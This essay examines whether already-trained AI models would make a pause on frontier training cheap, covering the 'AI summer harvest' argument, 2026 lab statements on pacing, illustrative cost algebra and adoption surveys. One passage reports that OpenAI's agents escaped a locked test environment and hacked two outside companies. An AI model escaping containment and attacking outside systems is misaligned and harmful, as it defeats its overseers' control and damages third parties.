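# Already-trained AI models as a substitute that lowers the cost of pausing frontier training

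## The argument that existing models make a pause tolerable

An AI pause is a proposed halt on training more capable AI models, while people keep using existing ones. Campaigners and researchers have called for one since 2023, and since the summer of 2026 some of the leading AI companies have discussed it too, mostly as a way to gain time for safety research and for governments to catch up. A common worry is that a pause would delay the speedups people expect better models to bring to medicine, science and ordinary office work. Some supporters answer that little would be lost for years, because firms and households use only a small part of what existing models can do. Whether they are right depends on what exactly a pause would stop.

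### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers use thousands of specialised chips to adjust these parameters for weeks or months until the network predicts text well. This process, called pretraining, produces a base model. Frontier training is training intended to produce a finished model more capable than any that exists.

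The developer then post-trains the base model so that it answers questions instead of just continuing a text, and declines some requests. Post-training ranges from light fine-tuning, such as a law firm training a model on a few thousand of its own contracts, to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts enormous numbers of tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

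Inference is running the trained model to answer users or do work. Each answer takes computing time, which the provider either charges for or pays for itself. Inference alone gives a firm little more than a chatbot. Longer pieces of work require a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can open a file, run a program, look at the result and try again. The next step, integration, is slow and happens mostly at the customer's end. The firm connects the model to its records, decides who checks the output and who answers for mistakes, and reorganises jobs around it. Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology through a whole economy, including this reorganisation.

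A pause would stop frontier training but leave inference and integration alone. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the best-known proposal, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban systems already on the market or stop AI research in general. It was addressing the very few companies able to train at the largest scale. It suggested that regulators could set a threshold for the total computation in a training run, since most researchers consider that a fair proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be.

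It is hard to decide which kinds of post-training a pause should cover. No one proposes to stop a law firm from fine-tuning an existing model on its contracts. But a developer who applies enough reinforcement learning to an old base model may produce something more capable than any existing model, which amounts to frontier training. Research raises a similar problem, because companies constantly run smaller experiments in search of better methods, and a rule that stops only the largest runs lets those experiments continue. People who talk about a "pause" can therefore mean quite different restrictions, with different downsides.

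### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. Existing models hold large undeployed value. That is the benefit they could yield if people adopted and integrated them fully, less what they yield now.
2. Adoption and integration can release that value without new frontier training.
3. So the loss from a pause is small for some time.

The conclusion does not quite follow as it stands. People would go on adopting existing models with or without a pause, so the value still to be gained from those models cannot by itself make the cost of a pause low. That cost is the extra benefit that newer models would have brought in the meantime. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, which its supporters often leave unstated, that slow adoption would have limited the benefit from newer models too. In other words, training dependence, the share of AI's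 near-term economic value that needs new frontier training, has to be low.

Suppose a hospital needs four years to bring an existing model into its record-keeping, mostly for procurement, privacy review and staff training, and a better model would come out after one year without a pause. If the hospital would have to go through the same steps with the better model, it would lose very little from a pause over those four years. But if the better model could navigate the records system on its own and make most of the steps unnecessary, the hospital would lose years of benefit, even though the existing model has the same amount of unused value in both cases.

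The conclusion also concerns only how much people would give up by pausing. A person can accept every step of the argument and still oppose a pause, for example because they think rivals would ignore it or nobody would use the time well.

### "AI summer" in 2023

The argument first circulated as a metaphor. On 16 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, posted on Twitter a remark about a summer of AI that an acquaintance had made off the cuff in a private chat. Six days later, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Anthony Aguirre of the institute (*The Pause Letter*, 2024).

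Most of "Pause Giant AI Experiments" is about danger. The letter turns to economics at the end, where it promises an "AI summer" in which "we reap the rewards" of the systems already built and society gets a chance to adapt. It also calls for research to focus on making those systems more accurate, safer and easier to interpret, so existing models could improve considerably during the pause. The letter doesn't estimate how large the rewards would be, but it hardly needed to for a six-month pause, which limits how much the world could lose.

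Yudkowsky's own version had no end date. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that if it were up to him, AI would go "this far and no further". People would wait and enjoy the benefits of the models they already had, with no larger training runs. Someone who wants an indefinite stop and considers it tolerable has to believe either that existing models will keep providing benefits for a very long time or that the danger justifies almost any sacrifice. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the second.

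*AI Summer Harvest* (2023), a short post on the forum LessWrong, turned the metaphor into an economic claim. It argued that a farmer "gains nothing by sowing seeds faster than they can harvest crops", and that a laboratory likewise gains nothing by scaling up models faster than the economy can turn them into products, so slowing down should impose no significant economic cost. The post added "harvest" to the name because "AI summer" already meant a period of fast AI development, and it recommended the phrase as the main way to persuade policymakers and the public to accept delay. It favoured pacing, meaning slower growth in frontier capability, over a full stop. Its target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would let the scale of training grow by a factor of 10^0.2, or roughly 58 per cent, each year.

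The farmer comparison fits society better than it fits an AI company. A farmer with a full barn has no reason to sow more, but a company whose model beats a rival's can take the rival's customers even if total demand stays the same. So society could lose little by waiting even if any one company would lose a lot.

Readers of the post quickly raised other objections. One argued that a freeze would produce a hardware overhang (now more often called a compute overhang), because chips would pile up while nobody trained on them. When the freeze ended, the reader said, hundreds or thousands of groups could train strong systems, where only a handful could before. That reader preferred slow, continuous growth to any attempt to hold AI at one level. Another feared that if a pause passed uneventfully, people would conclude that those urging caution had raised a false alarm.

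### Observers who want no pause

As training continued, people who were not campaigning for a pause also claimed that existing models had unused value. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about how people use AI, told Knowledge at Wharton at the end of 2025 that development could stop that day and ten years of disruption would still follow. An essay in a collection on human resilience, published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), similarly forecast that if everyone had stopped improving models in January 2026, the existing ones would still have transformed the world over a period of years, as smartphones and the internet did. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the longest timescale. It divides AI's progress into four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation, when organisations and whole industries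 rebuild themselves around the technology. In its account, adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where people took up coding agents early.

These are judgements by informed observers, and they range from years to decades. They also concern change, which is not necessarily beneficial. Mollick's estimate is for ten years of disruption, which would include people losing work.

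Mollick returned to the subject in September 2026, when models were more capable. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) wrote that the abilities of current models are "barely being used" and often not well understood. He described the capability overhang as the gap between what the models can do and what almost anyone does with them. He judged that two models available that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, could already transform large parts of the economy and, with proper guidance, reliably do weeks' worth of human work. He had one of them turn Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a playable 3D game. The other reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, and placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots. Mollick had not known that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a professional 3D modelling program,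 until he watched it do so.

The Blender episode is probably the most telling of these because it points to a reason for the overhang: even someone who tests models for a living does not know everything they can do. The demonstrations are weaker evidence of economic value. A 3D Zork is impressive, but few people would have paid for weeks of skilled labour to get one. Even a wide capability overhang could leave only modest value undeployed if much of the unused ability is not needed. Mollick also drew no conclusion about a pause. He was advising individuals, who he thinks get more out of AI when they bring expertise, broad knowledge, taste and initiative to it.

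### Pausing and pacing in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic argued that the mechanism was needed because AI now does much of the work of building AI and might in time design its own successors. It wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause, and expected to do so itself if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, be able to check on one another, and agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

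The same document contains a version of the harvest premise. Anthropic would expect major changes even if capabilities stayed frozen at their June 2026 level. Its example came from Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck moved from finding them to patching them. A model that was better at finding flaws would add little until patching caught up, which is almost exactly the farmer's situation. However, Anthropic thought progress was unlikely to level off on its own.

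In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names and noted endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic. He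 also went further than the harvest argument, saying he would expect *more* diffusion and more sales if laboratories moved resources into safety and raw capabilities slowed a little.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the statement, and in September he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had been persuaded by AI's growing role in speeding up its own development and by the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments worldwide. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

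Amodei also wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively. In his view, using them to study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He sees current models as an almost endless source of insight, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His argument concerns the benefits of a delay, with existing models as research subjects, while the harvest argument concerns the drawbacks of a delay and treats existing models as working tools.

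Amodei still opposes a pause. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits to offer, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He instead proposed principles for legislation, including a limit on how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one. The harvest argument addresses only his point about benefits. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That would presumably require better models than today's, and if so, a pause would delay the benefits he cares about most.

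Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then to try hard for an international deal. The group's modelling suggests why Lifland would pause research as a whole rather than only training. It estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate doesn't directly apply to a worldwide halt on frontier training, which would be far broader, but it does suggest that a halt narrow enough to be easy to tolerate might also buy very little time.

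The dispute over the harvest argument comes down to a handful of its assumptions, some stated and some not:

- that the unused value is large, and consists of benefits people want rather than abilities they have no use for;
- that firms can release it with the models they have, without waiting for more reliable ones;
- that the companies serving those models could pay their way, and keep their investors, with nothing new to sell;
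- that competitors, in China above all, would stop as well;
- that better algorithms and accumulating chips would not undo the pause from within, or make its end more dangerous than its beginning.

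## How the cost of a pause is reckoned

The cost of a pause is the gap between two paths, one on which developers keep releasing more capable models and one on which they stop while people go on adopting the existing ones. A pause can have a cost even if the second path keeps rising. Nobody will ever observe both paths, so every estimate involves some guesswork. Peter McCluskey's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), for example, compares AI revenue year by year to 2040 with and without a pause.

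### Two paths in numbers

Some simple algebra helps to keep the paths apart. Let K(t) be the value that the best models of year t could yield each year if everyone who could benefit used them fully. Let a(t) be the share of that potential people have actually adopted. The value in use is then

V(t) = a(t)K(t)

and the undeployed value is what remains, (1 − a(t))K(t). A pause holds K at its starting level while a goes on rising. In practice K would creep up a little even then, because developers can improve a model after training it, but a fixed K keeps the arithmetic simple.

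The numbers that follow are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured K or a for a whole economy. Suppose K starts at 100 and would grow by 30 per cent a year without a pause. Suppose also that people use 10 per cent of the potential at the start and that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears completion:

a(t) = 1/(1 + 9e^(−0.5t))

Adoption then reaches about 15 per cent after one year, 33 per cent after three and 58 per cent after five. Because K stays at 100 during the pause, the value in use on the paused path is about 15, 33 and 58 at those same points.

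Without a pause, the result depends on how quickly people take up new capability. They might absorb it at once, using the same share of each new model's potential as they used of the old one's. A firm that has already built its work around a model is roughly in this position, since it only needs to swap in the new one. In that case, after five years K would be about 371 and people would use 58 per cent of it, which gives about 214, compared with 58 with a pause.

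Each year's gain might instead have to spread from a low level, as the original models did. The 30 points of potential that developers add in the first year would start at 10 per cent use and follow the same adoption curve. The 39 points from the second year would start a year later, and so on. In year three the newer models would then contribute 30 × 0.23 + 39 × 0.15 + 50.7 × 0.10, or about 18 points. The last row of the table shows the same process starting from 1 per cent use.

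| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in use with a pause | 15 | 33 | 58 |
| Gap if people absorb new capability at once | 5 | 40 | 156 |
| Gap if each year's gain spreads from 10 per cent | 3 | 18 | 57 |
| Gap if each year's gain spreads from 1 per cent | 0.3 | 2 | 7 |

The paused path is the same in all three cases. People start with 90 points of undeployed value, and after five years they get nearly six times as much from AI as they did at the start. Yet the loss in year five ranges from 7 to 156 points. People keep getting more from AI during the pause by drawing on the unused value, but the size of the loss depends on how fast they would have put new capability to use.

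If absorption is instant, the level of adoption, a, doesn't affect the proportion of value lost. That proportion is (aK(t) − 100a)/aK(t), which simplifies to 1 − 100/K(t). After five years people would have 73 per cent less value from AI than they could have had, whether they were using a tenth of its potential or nearly all of it. Low adoption alone therefore isn't enough to support the harvest argument, which needs conditions like those in the bottom row of the table.

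No row covers the possibility that better models, such as the one that could navigate the hospital's records on its own, speed up adoption. If new models raised the rate in the curve from 0.5 to 0.7, and people still absorbed new capability immediately, the gap in year five would grow from 156 to about 234.

Slow diffusion also postpones part of the cost. When gains spread from 10 per cent, the models that would have come out in the first year are worth only 3 points that year, but about 14 by year five and eventually close to 30. A year into a pause, there would be little sign of economic damage, because most of the lost benefit would have come later. Over the five years, the gap with slow diffusion adds up to about 120 points, compared with about 175 from the existing models. With instant absorption, the gap adds up to 300.

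### Electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects that a pause would forgo enormous gains. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett cites simple growth models predicting that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold. Barnett argues that AI would then drive the vast majority of innovation and improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be much like stopping technology altogether. Barnett compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was technically one technology among many, but pausing it would have threatened progress in most of the others.

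A pause on frontier training would be less drastic than that, since people could go on using AI. A closer equivalent would be to freeze electrical designs in 1880 but let everyone install as many dynamos and light bulbs as they liked. Hardly anyone would have noticed for the first few years, because almost nobody had electricity. But engineers developed practical transformers only later in the 1880s, and without them a power station could not economically supply customers more than a mile or two away. By 1920 the loss would have been immense, however widely people had adopted the 1880 equipment. Barnett's comparison therefore still holds for a long pause, provided that today's models are as far from maturity as those dynamos were, but it is much weaker for a pause of a year or two.

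One reader commented that growth would still accelerate to "comfortably above 5%/year" if basic AI intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, because people would continue to adapt AI to things like robotics. Barnett was very sceptical and asked whether the reader assumed that a pause would exempt general-purpose robots. The reader did, and argued that current AI has enough general intelligence to replace a fair amount of manual labour. The reader considered the remaining problems expensive but fairly ordinary, since manufacturers have to work out which robots to mass-produce and train them for particular jobs, and may need chips that use less energy.

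The reader expected robots to replace at least 10 per cent of manual labour by 2030, even with a pause by 2027. Barnett was pretty confident that they would not, with or without a pause. Barnett acknowledged that the disagreement might depend on definitions, but rejected the forecast if it meant that robots could fully replace humans in a tenth of the physical tasks that Americans did entirely by hand at the start of 2026.

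McCluskey makes much the same case about robots in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). He expects them to match a typical human at general-purpose labour around the end of this decade, and thinks hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. But he writes that robot software still needs more data and computing power, which means some kinds of pause could slow robotics.

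Barnett raised that problem too. Barnett understands most advocates of a pause to want limits on AI companies' supply of GPUs, the chips that train and run models, and scarcer GPUs would make robotics projects more expensive. The effect would be smaller than on language models, since robot developers lack data more than computing power, but one of their main sources of data is simulation, which also takes a lot of computing. A rule that stopped only the largest language-model training runs would do much less harm to robotics, and might even free some chips for it. The reader's forecast is therefore more plausible for a narrow pause than for a general limit on chips.

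The reader also suggested that robot makers have some reason to wait a year or two before settling on designs, because the AI of 2028 will probably learn particular jobs faster. If so, a pause might prompt some of them to start building sooner. Adoption would then rise faster on the paused path than in the algebra above, and the gap would shrink.

Still, the cost of a pause also depends on how fast the economy would grow without one. The same reader considers growth above 10 per cent a year close to inevitable. If the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year without a pause and by 5 per cent with one, the pause would leave it about 4.5 per cent smaller after one year than it could have been, and 21 per cent smaller after five. The pause would be extremely expensive even though people would be living through a boom. Barnett could therefore be right about the size of the gap even if the reader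 is right about growth during a pause.

### The missing estimate

On 1 September 2026, in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie Guthmann asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to help estimate how much benefit the world would lose per unit of time if it stopped or heavily slowed frontier training. Guthmann had not seen great analysis of the question and admitted that it was vague.

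Guthmann sketches a fairly generous pause, in which developers would publish the parameters of Fable or Astra, or open models would reach that level within a year or so. A team could still fine-tune these models, using perhaps a hundredth of the original training computation each year. People could also improve the harnesses and the interfaces through which other software calls the models, build new companies and workflows around them, and run data centres more efficiently. Guthmann wanted to know how much such a pause would lower growth in GDP and in capabilities over one, five and n years.

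It makes sense to ask about potential and value in use separately, because a pause can affect them very differently. In the bottom row of the table, potential after five years is 73 per cent lower than it would have been without a pause, but value in use is only about 11 per cent lower. Guthmann also mentioned welfare, which GDP measures badly. If the lack of a better model delayed a cure by a year, the resulting deaths would hardly affect GDP.

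No one appears to have published a direct answer since, but economists have estimated how much AI as a whole might add to output. Leaving aside any financial shock, these estimates give a rough ceiling on the cost of a pause, because a pause cannot cost more than everything AI would have added.

Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford, has one of the lower estimates of how much AI would add to the economy. He treats production as a set of tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, so the tasks people still have to do limit total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent.

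The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. In the standard version of such a model, making a share s of inputs free and unlimited multiplies output by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If s is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor attributes to Jones, output is multiplied by 0.5^(−0.25), or about 1.19. If σ were 0.5, the same automation would double output. McCluskey objects that the elasticity stops mattering once robots can also do the remaining tasks.

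If Jones is roughly right, a short pause would cost little. His 19 per cent gain in GDP would arrive over a few decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, it would add a little under 0.9 per cent to GDP each year, so five years without any of it would leave the economy about 4 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. That estimate assumes existing models contribute none of the gain, and the loss would be smaller if they contributed some.

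Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, arrive at a higher figure. They agree with technologists that an explosion in capabilities has begun, but expect it to affect GDP with long and variable lags. They consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years than the 10 to 15 per cent Amodei has suggested. If growth without AI would be about 2 per cent, a pause that removed AI's whole contribution would leave the economy about 11 per cent smaller after five years than it would be without the pause. Existing models would still supply some of that contribution, perhaps a lot of it if the lags are as long as Moll and Imas think. But those lags also mean that much of the cost of a pause would come after it ended.

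The widest range comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's economists and their co-authors model what AI could do to the American economy by 2030. In a scenario where adoption lags behind capability and people still do most knowledge work, GDP is 8.3 per cent higher than it would be without AI, according to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*. That is about $2.8 trillion a year. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and GDP is 32.4 per cent higher, or about $10.9 trillion.

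Both figures measure the gap between AI and no AI, so a pause would cost less than either. In the first scenario it would probably cost a good deal less, since slow adoption is already the constraint and existing models could supply part of the gain. The extreme scenario likely requires AI that improves itself, which a pause would be meant to prevent, so most of the $10.9 trillion would be lost or delayed.

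Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also puts the model online, where readers can enter their own predictions about AI capabilities and see the economy they imply. Someone could run it once with capabilities frozen at today's level and once with them still rising, and the difference would give Guthmann a rough first estimate for the United States.

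## How much value existing models hold unused, and why it is unused

That comparison requires knowing how much of existing models' potential people already use. In the algebra above, undeployed value is (1 − a)K, where K is the value the models could yield and a is the share people have adopted. Surveys give a rough idea of a. K is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much work the models could do well if firms set them up properly.

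### How many firms use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau has tracked businesses' use of AI for most of the period since GPT-4. Every two weeks it sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses, and since September 2023 it has asked whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes at first and about 10 per cent by late 2025. That November the Bureau broadened the question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, which raised the result to about 18 per cent. The rate then stayed between 17 and 20 per cent until early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of October it was 24.6 per cent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the Census data.

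Large firms are roughly twice as likely as small ones to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted the same survey by firm size and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. (He also notes that an executive order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October, so the series may be about to break again.) Because large firms employ so many people, the share of workers at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, put adoption at 18 per cent of firms around the turn of the year, but at 32 per cent when weighted by employment. Among the adopters, 57 per cent used AI in three or fewer business functions.

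Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey, run with central banks, of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) uses spending records from Ramp, a corporate payments company, which show whether a firm pays for any AI product. In Britain, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is based on telephone interviews. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that adoption there doubled in a year from 16 per cent, and reached 45 per cent among property firms. The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which asked individuals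 about the organisations they work for.

| Source | Who supplied the data | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census survey, from Kent Applied | US businesses of all sizes | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| UK government survey, from Ingham | 3,503 businesses | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp records, from FRED Blog | US firms' corporate spending | September 2026 | More than half |
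| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 individuals | May–June 2026 | 89% |

Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Most of the spread comes from who is surveyed and what counts as use. The Census Bureau, for example, gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank and asks only about the last two weeks. The choice of survey matters less for the harvest argument than this spread suggests, because even the firms that use AI mostly use it lightly. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged 1.5 hours a week with AI, under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that small businesses used an average of 1.6 AI tools in July 2026, up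 from 1.4 three years earlier. Use among individual workers has grown a little faster. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 33 per cent in August 2024 in the Federal Reserve's data for the note.

So a is low, probably well below the share of firms that use AI at all.

### The 6 per cent who see results

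Almost 90 per cent of companies use AI but only 6 per cent see results, according to Fortune's summary of *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), a commentary by Ming Lu, a senior adviser at the investment firm KKR. Both figures come from McKinsey but differ slightly from what McKinsey reported.

The first one describes people. McKinsey's researchers surveyed 1,719 of them, from chief executives to ordinary employees, between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Of these, 89 per cent said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. (Lu's figure of 88 per cent matches McKinsey's previous survey, of nearly 2,000 people, covered in FM magazine's *Transformation-focused companies are outpacing others in AI*.) More than a third of the 2026 respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion a year. Very few companies are that large, so the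 result doesn't represent companies in general.

The 6 per cent figure uses a strict definition of "high performer". A respondent had to attribute at least 5 per cent of the organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) to AI and also describe the value it had gained as significant. Of the 1,521 respondents at organisations that use AI, 92 met both conditions. A company that attributed 3 per cent of its EBIT to AI would not qualify, although that would be a substantial gain. About 37 per cent of respondents reported at least some effect on EBIT. Among those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, about four in ten reported lower costs there.

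A fairer summary would be that nine in ten respondents work somewhere that uses AI, nearly four in ten think it has raised profits there, and 6 per cent think it has raised them a lot. These figures are self-reported, and a middle manager can only guess what share of a company's profits comes from AI.

More important for a pause, the 37 per cent and the 6 per cent both stayed flat from 2025 to 2026, even though the models improved greatly. Over the same year, the share of respondents at AI-using organisations who said AI was scaling across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 per cent. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, so the gains seem to be lost before they reach the organisations' accounts.

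In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of executives reported that AI had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, while those in the United States expected 2.25 per cent. If they are right, even a pause that removed all of that gain would leave productivity at these firms only 1.4 per cent lower after three years than it would have been.

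The forecast gives only weak support for a pause. The executives made it before the strongest models of 2026 came out, and most of these executives barely used AI. Firms have also been poor at predicting AI's effects on themselves. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents at AI-using organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said it had. In the American census data that Tabarrok discusses, 95.7 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment in the latest supplement, compared with 94.6 per cent two years earlier.

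### Electric motors

Economists call inventions such as electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because people eventually use them almost everywhere. Their benefits tend to arrive late, as in the standard example of factory electrification.

A nineteenth-century factory drove its machines from a single steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to each machine by leather belts. Owners therefore packed the machines close to the shafts, often over several floors. When electric motors arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept everything else. They saved some coal, but the work went on much as before. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. Separate motors became common in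 the United States only around the 1920s, some forty years after Edison opened his first power stations.

Lu thinks companies are now at the stage factories reached when they had installed a large electric motor but kept the old shafts. He blames accumulated organisational complexity for slow adoption, and his best evidence comes from earlier technologies. Enterprise resource planning systems, which run a company's orders, stock and accounts in one place, took 33 years to reach 57 per cent of American firms, while smartphones reached 80 per cent of Americans in seven. A person can start using a phone the day it arrives, but a company that installs a planning system has to change the way many of its departments work.

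However, electrification is weaker support for a pause than it first appears. Over those forty years, motors became smaller, cheaper and more reliable, and electricity became much cheaper. In 1890, putting a separate motor on every machine would have made little sense for most factory owners, even those open to new layouts. The delay was partly due to slow organisations and partly due to a wait for better equipment, which a freeze on designs would have prolonged.

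### Jones's weak links

Chad Jones, the economist behind the 19 per cent estimate in the previous section, offers a more general explanation in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Some tasks, which he calls weak links, limit total output. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because its rubber seals became brittle in the cold, no matter how good its other parts were.

Computers show how strong this effect can be. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at around 2 per cent a year. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones. With σ at 0.2, the formula from the previous section implies that unlimited free software would raise output by only about 0.5 per cent.

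Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti built a model that combines weak links with a feedback loop, in which automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas and the new ideas lead to more automation. They fitted it to historical data and simulated the next century or so. Growth in income per person starts at 1.4 per cent a year and rises slowly:

| | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
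| Annual growth in income per person | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Income per person relative to the earlier trend | 1.04× | 1.19× | 1.55× | 2.45× |

Jones's summary is that growth could explode, but slowly. People in 2040 would be only 4 per cent richer than on the earlier trend. If a three-year pause delayed the whole acceleration by three years, income would be about 1 per cent lower in 2040 than without the pause, and about 8 per cent lower in 2100, because growth would be much faster by then.

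Even those numbers may understate the economic loss from a pause. They assume that growth would continue at its old trend without AI, but Jones also considers the pessimistic possibility that it wouldn't. Electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth at 2 per cent, with each great invention taking over as the gains from the previous one ran out. If AI is the next such invention, stopping its development could push growth below the old trend.

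Using weak links to defend a pause has another difficulty. The weak link in a firm's use of AI may be the AI itself rather than something in the firm, such as its committees or old software.

### Slow organisations or unreliable models

These are the two main explanations for the gap between what models seem able to do and what firms gain from them.

The harvest argument relies on the explanation that value goes unused because organisations are slow to adopt models. Existing models could already do much of the remaining work, and better models would face the same delays.

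The other explanation is that the models aren't reliable enough. They do most of a job well and get some of it wrong, and nobody knows in advance which part. Someone has to check everything, so the firm saves less than it hoped. If so, firms would need better models to get the remaining value, and a pause would leave it unused.

Small differences in a model's reliability on each step can greatly change how often it completes a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors. It gets the whole job right about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). At 99.5 per cent per step, that rises to about 90 per cent.

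Whether two times in three is useful depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose the job takes a person 60 minutes, and that person has to do it from scratch whenever the model fails. If p is the chance of success and c the minutes spent checking, the average time with the model is

c + 60(1 − p)

With 15 minutes of checking, the weaker model brings the average down to about 35 minutes and the better one to about 21. With 40 minutes of checking, the weaker model saves no time, while the better one saves about 14 minutes. Programmers can often check quickly by running the code. A lawyer who needs to confirm that a contract omits nothing important may have to reread almost everything.

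The two explanations also overlap. A firm can reduce c by reorganising, for example by having the model show its sources or by checking only the steps where a mistake would be expensive. Developers can also help by building better harnesses. A model that is too unreliable for a firm as currently organised could be good enough after two years of these changes.

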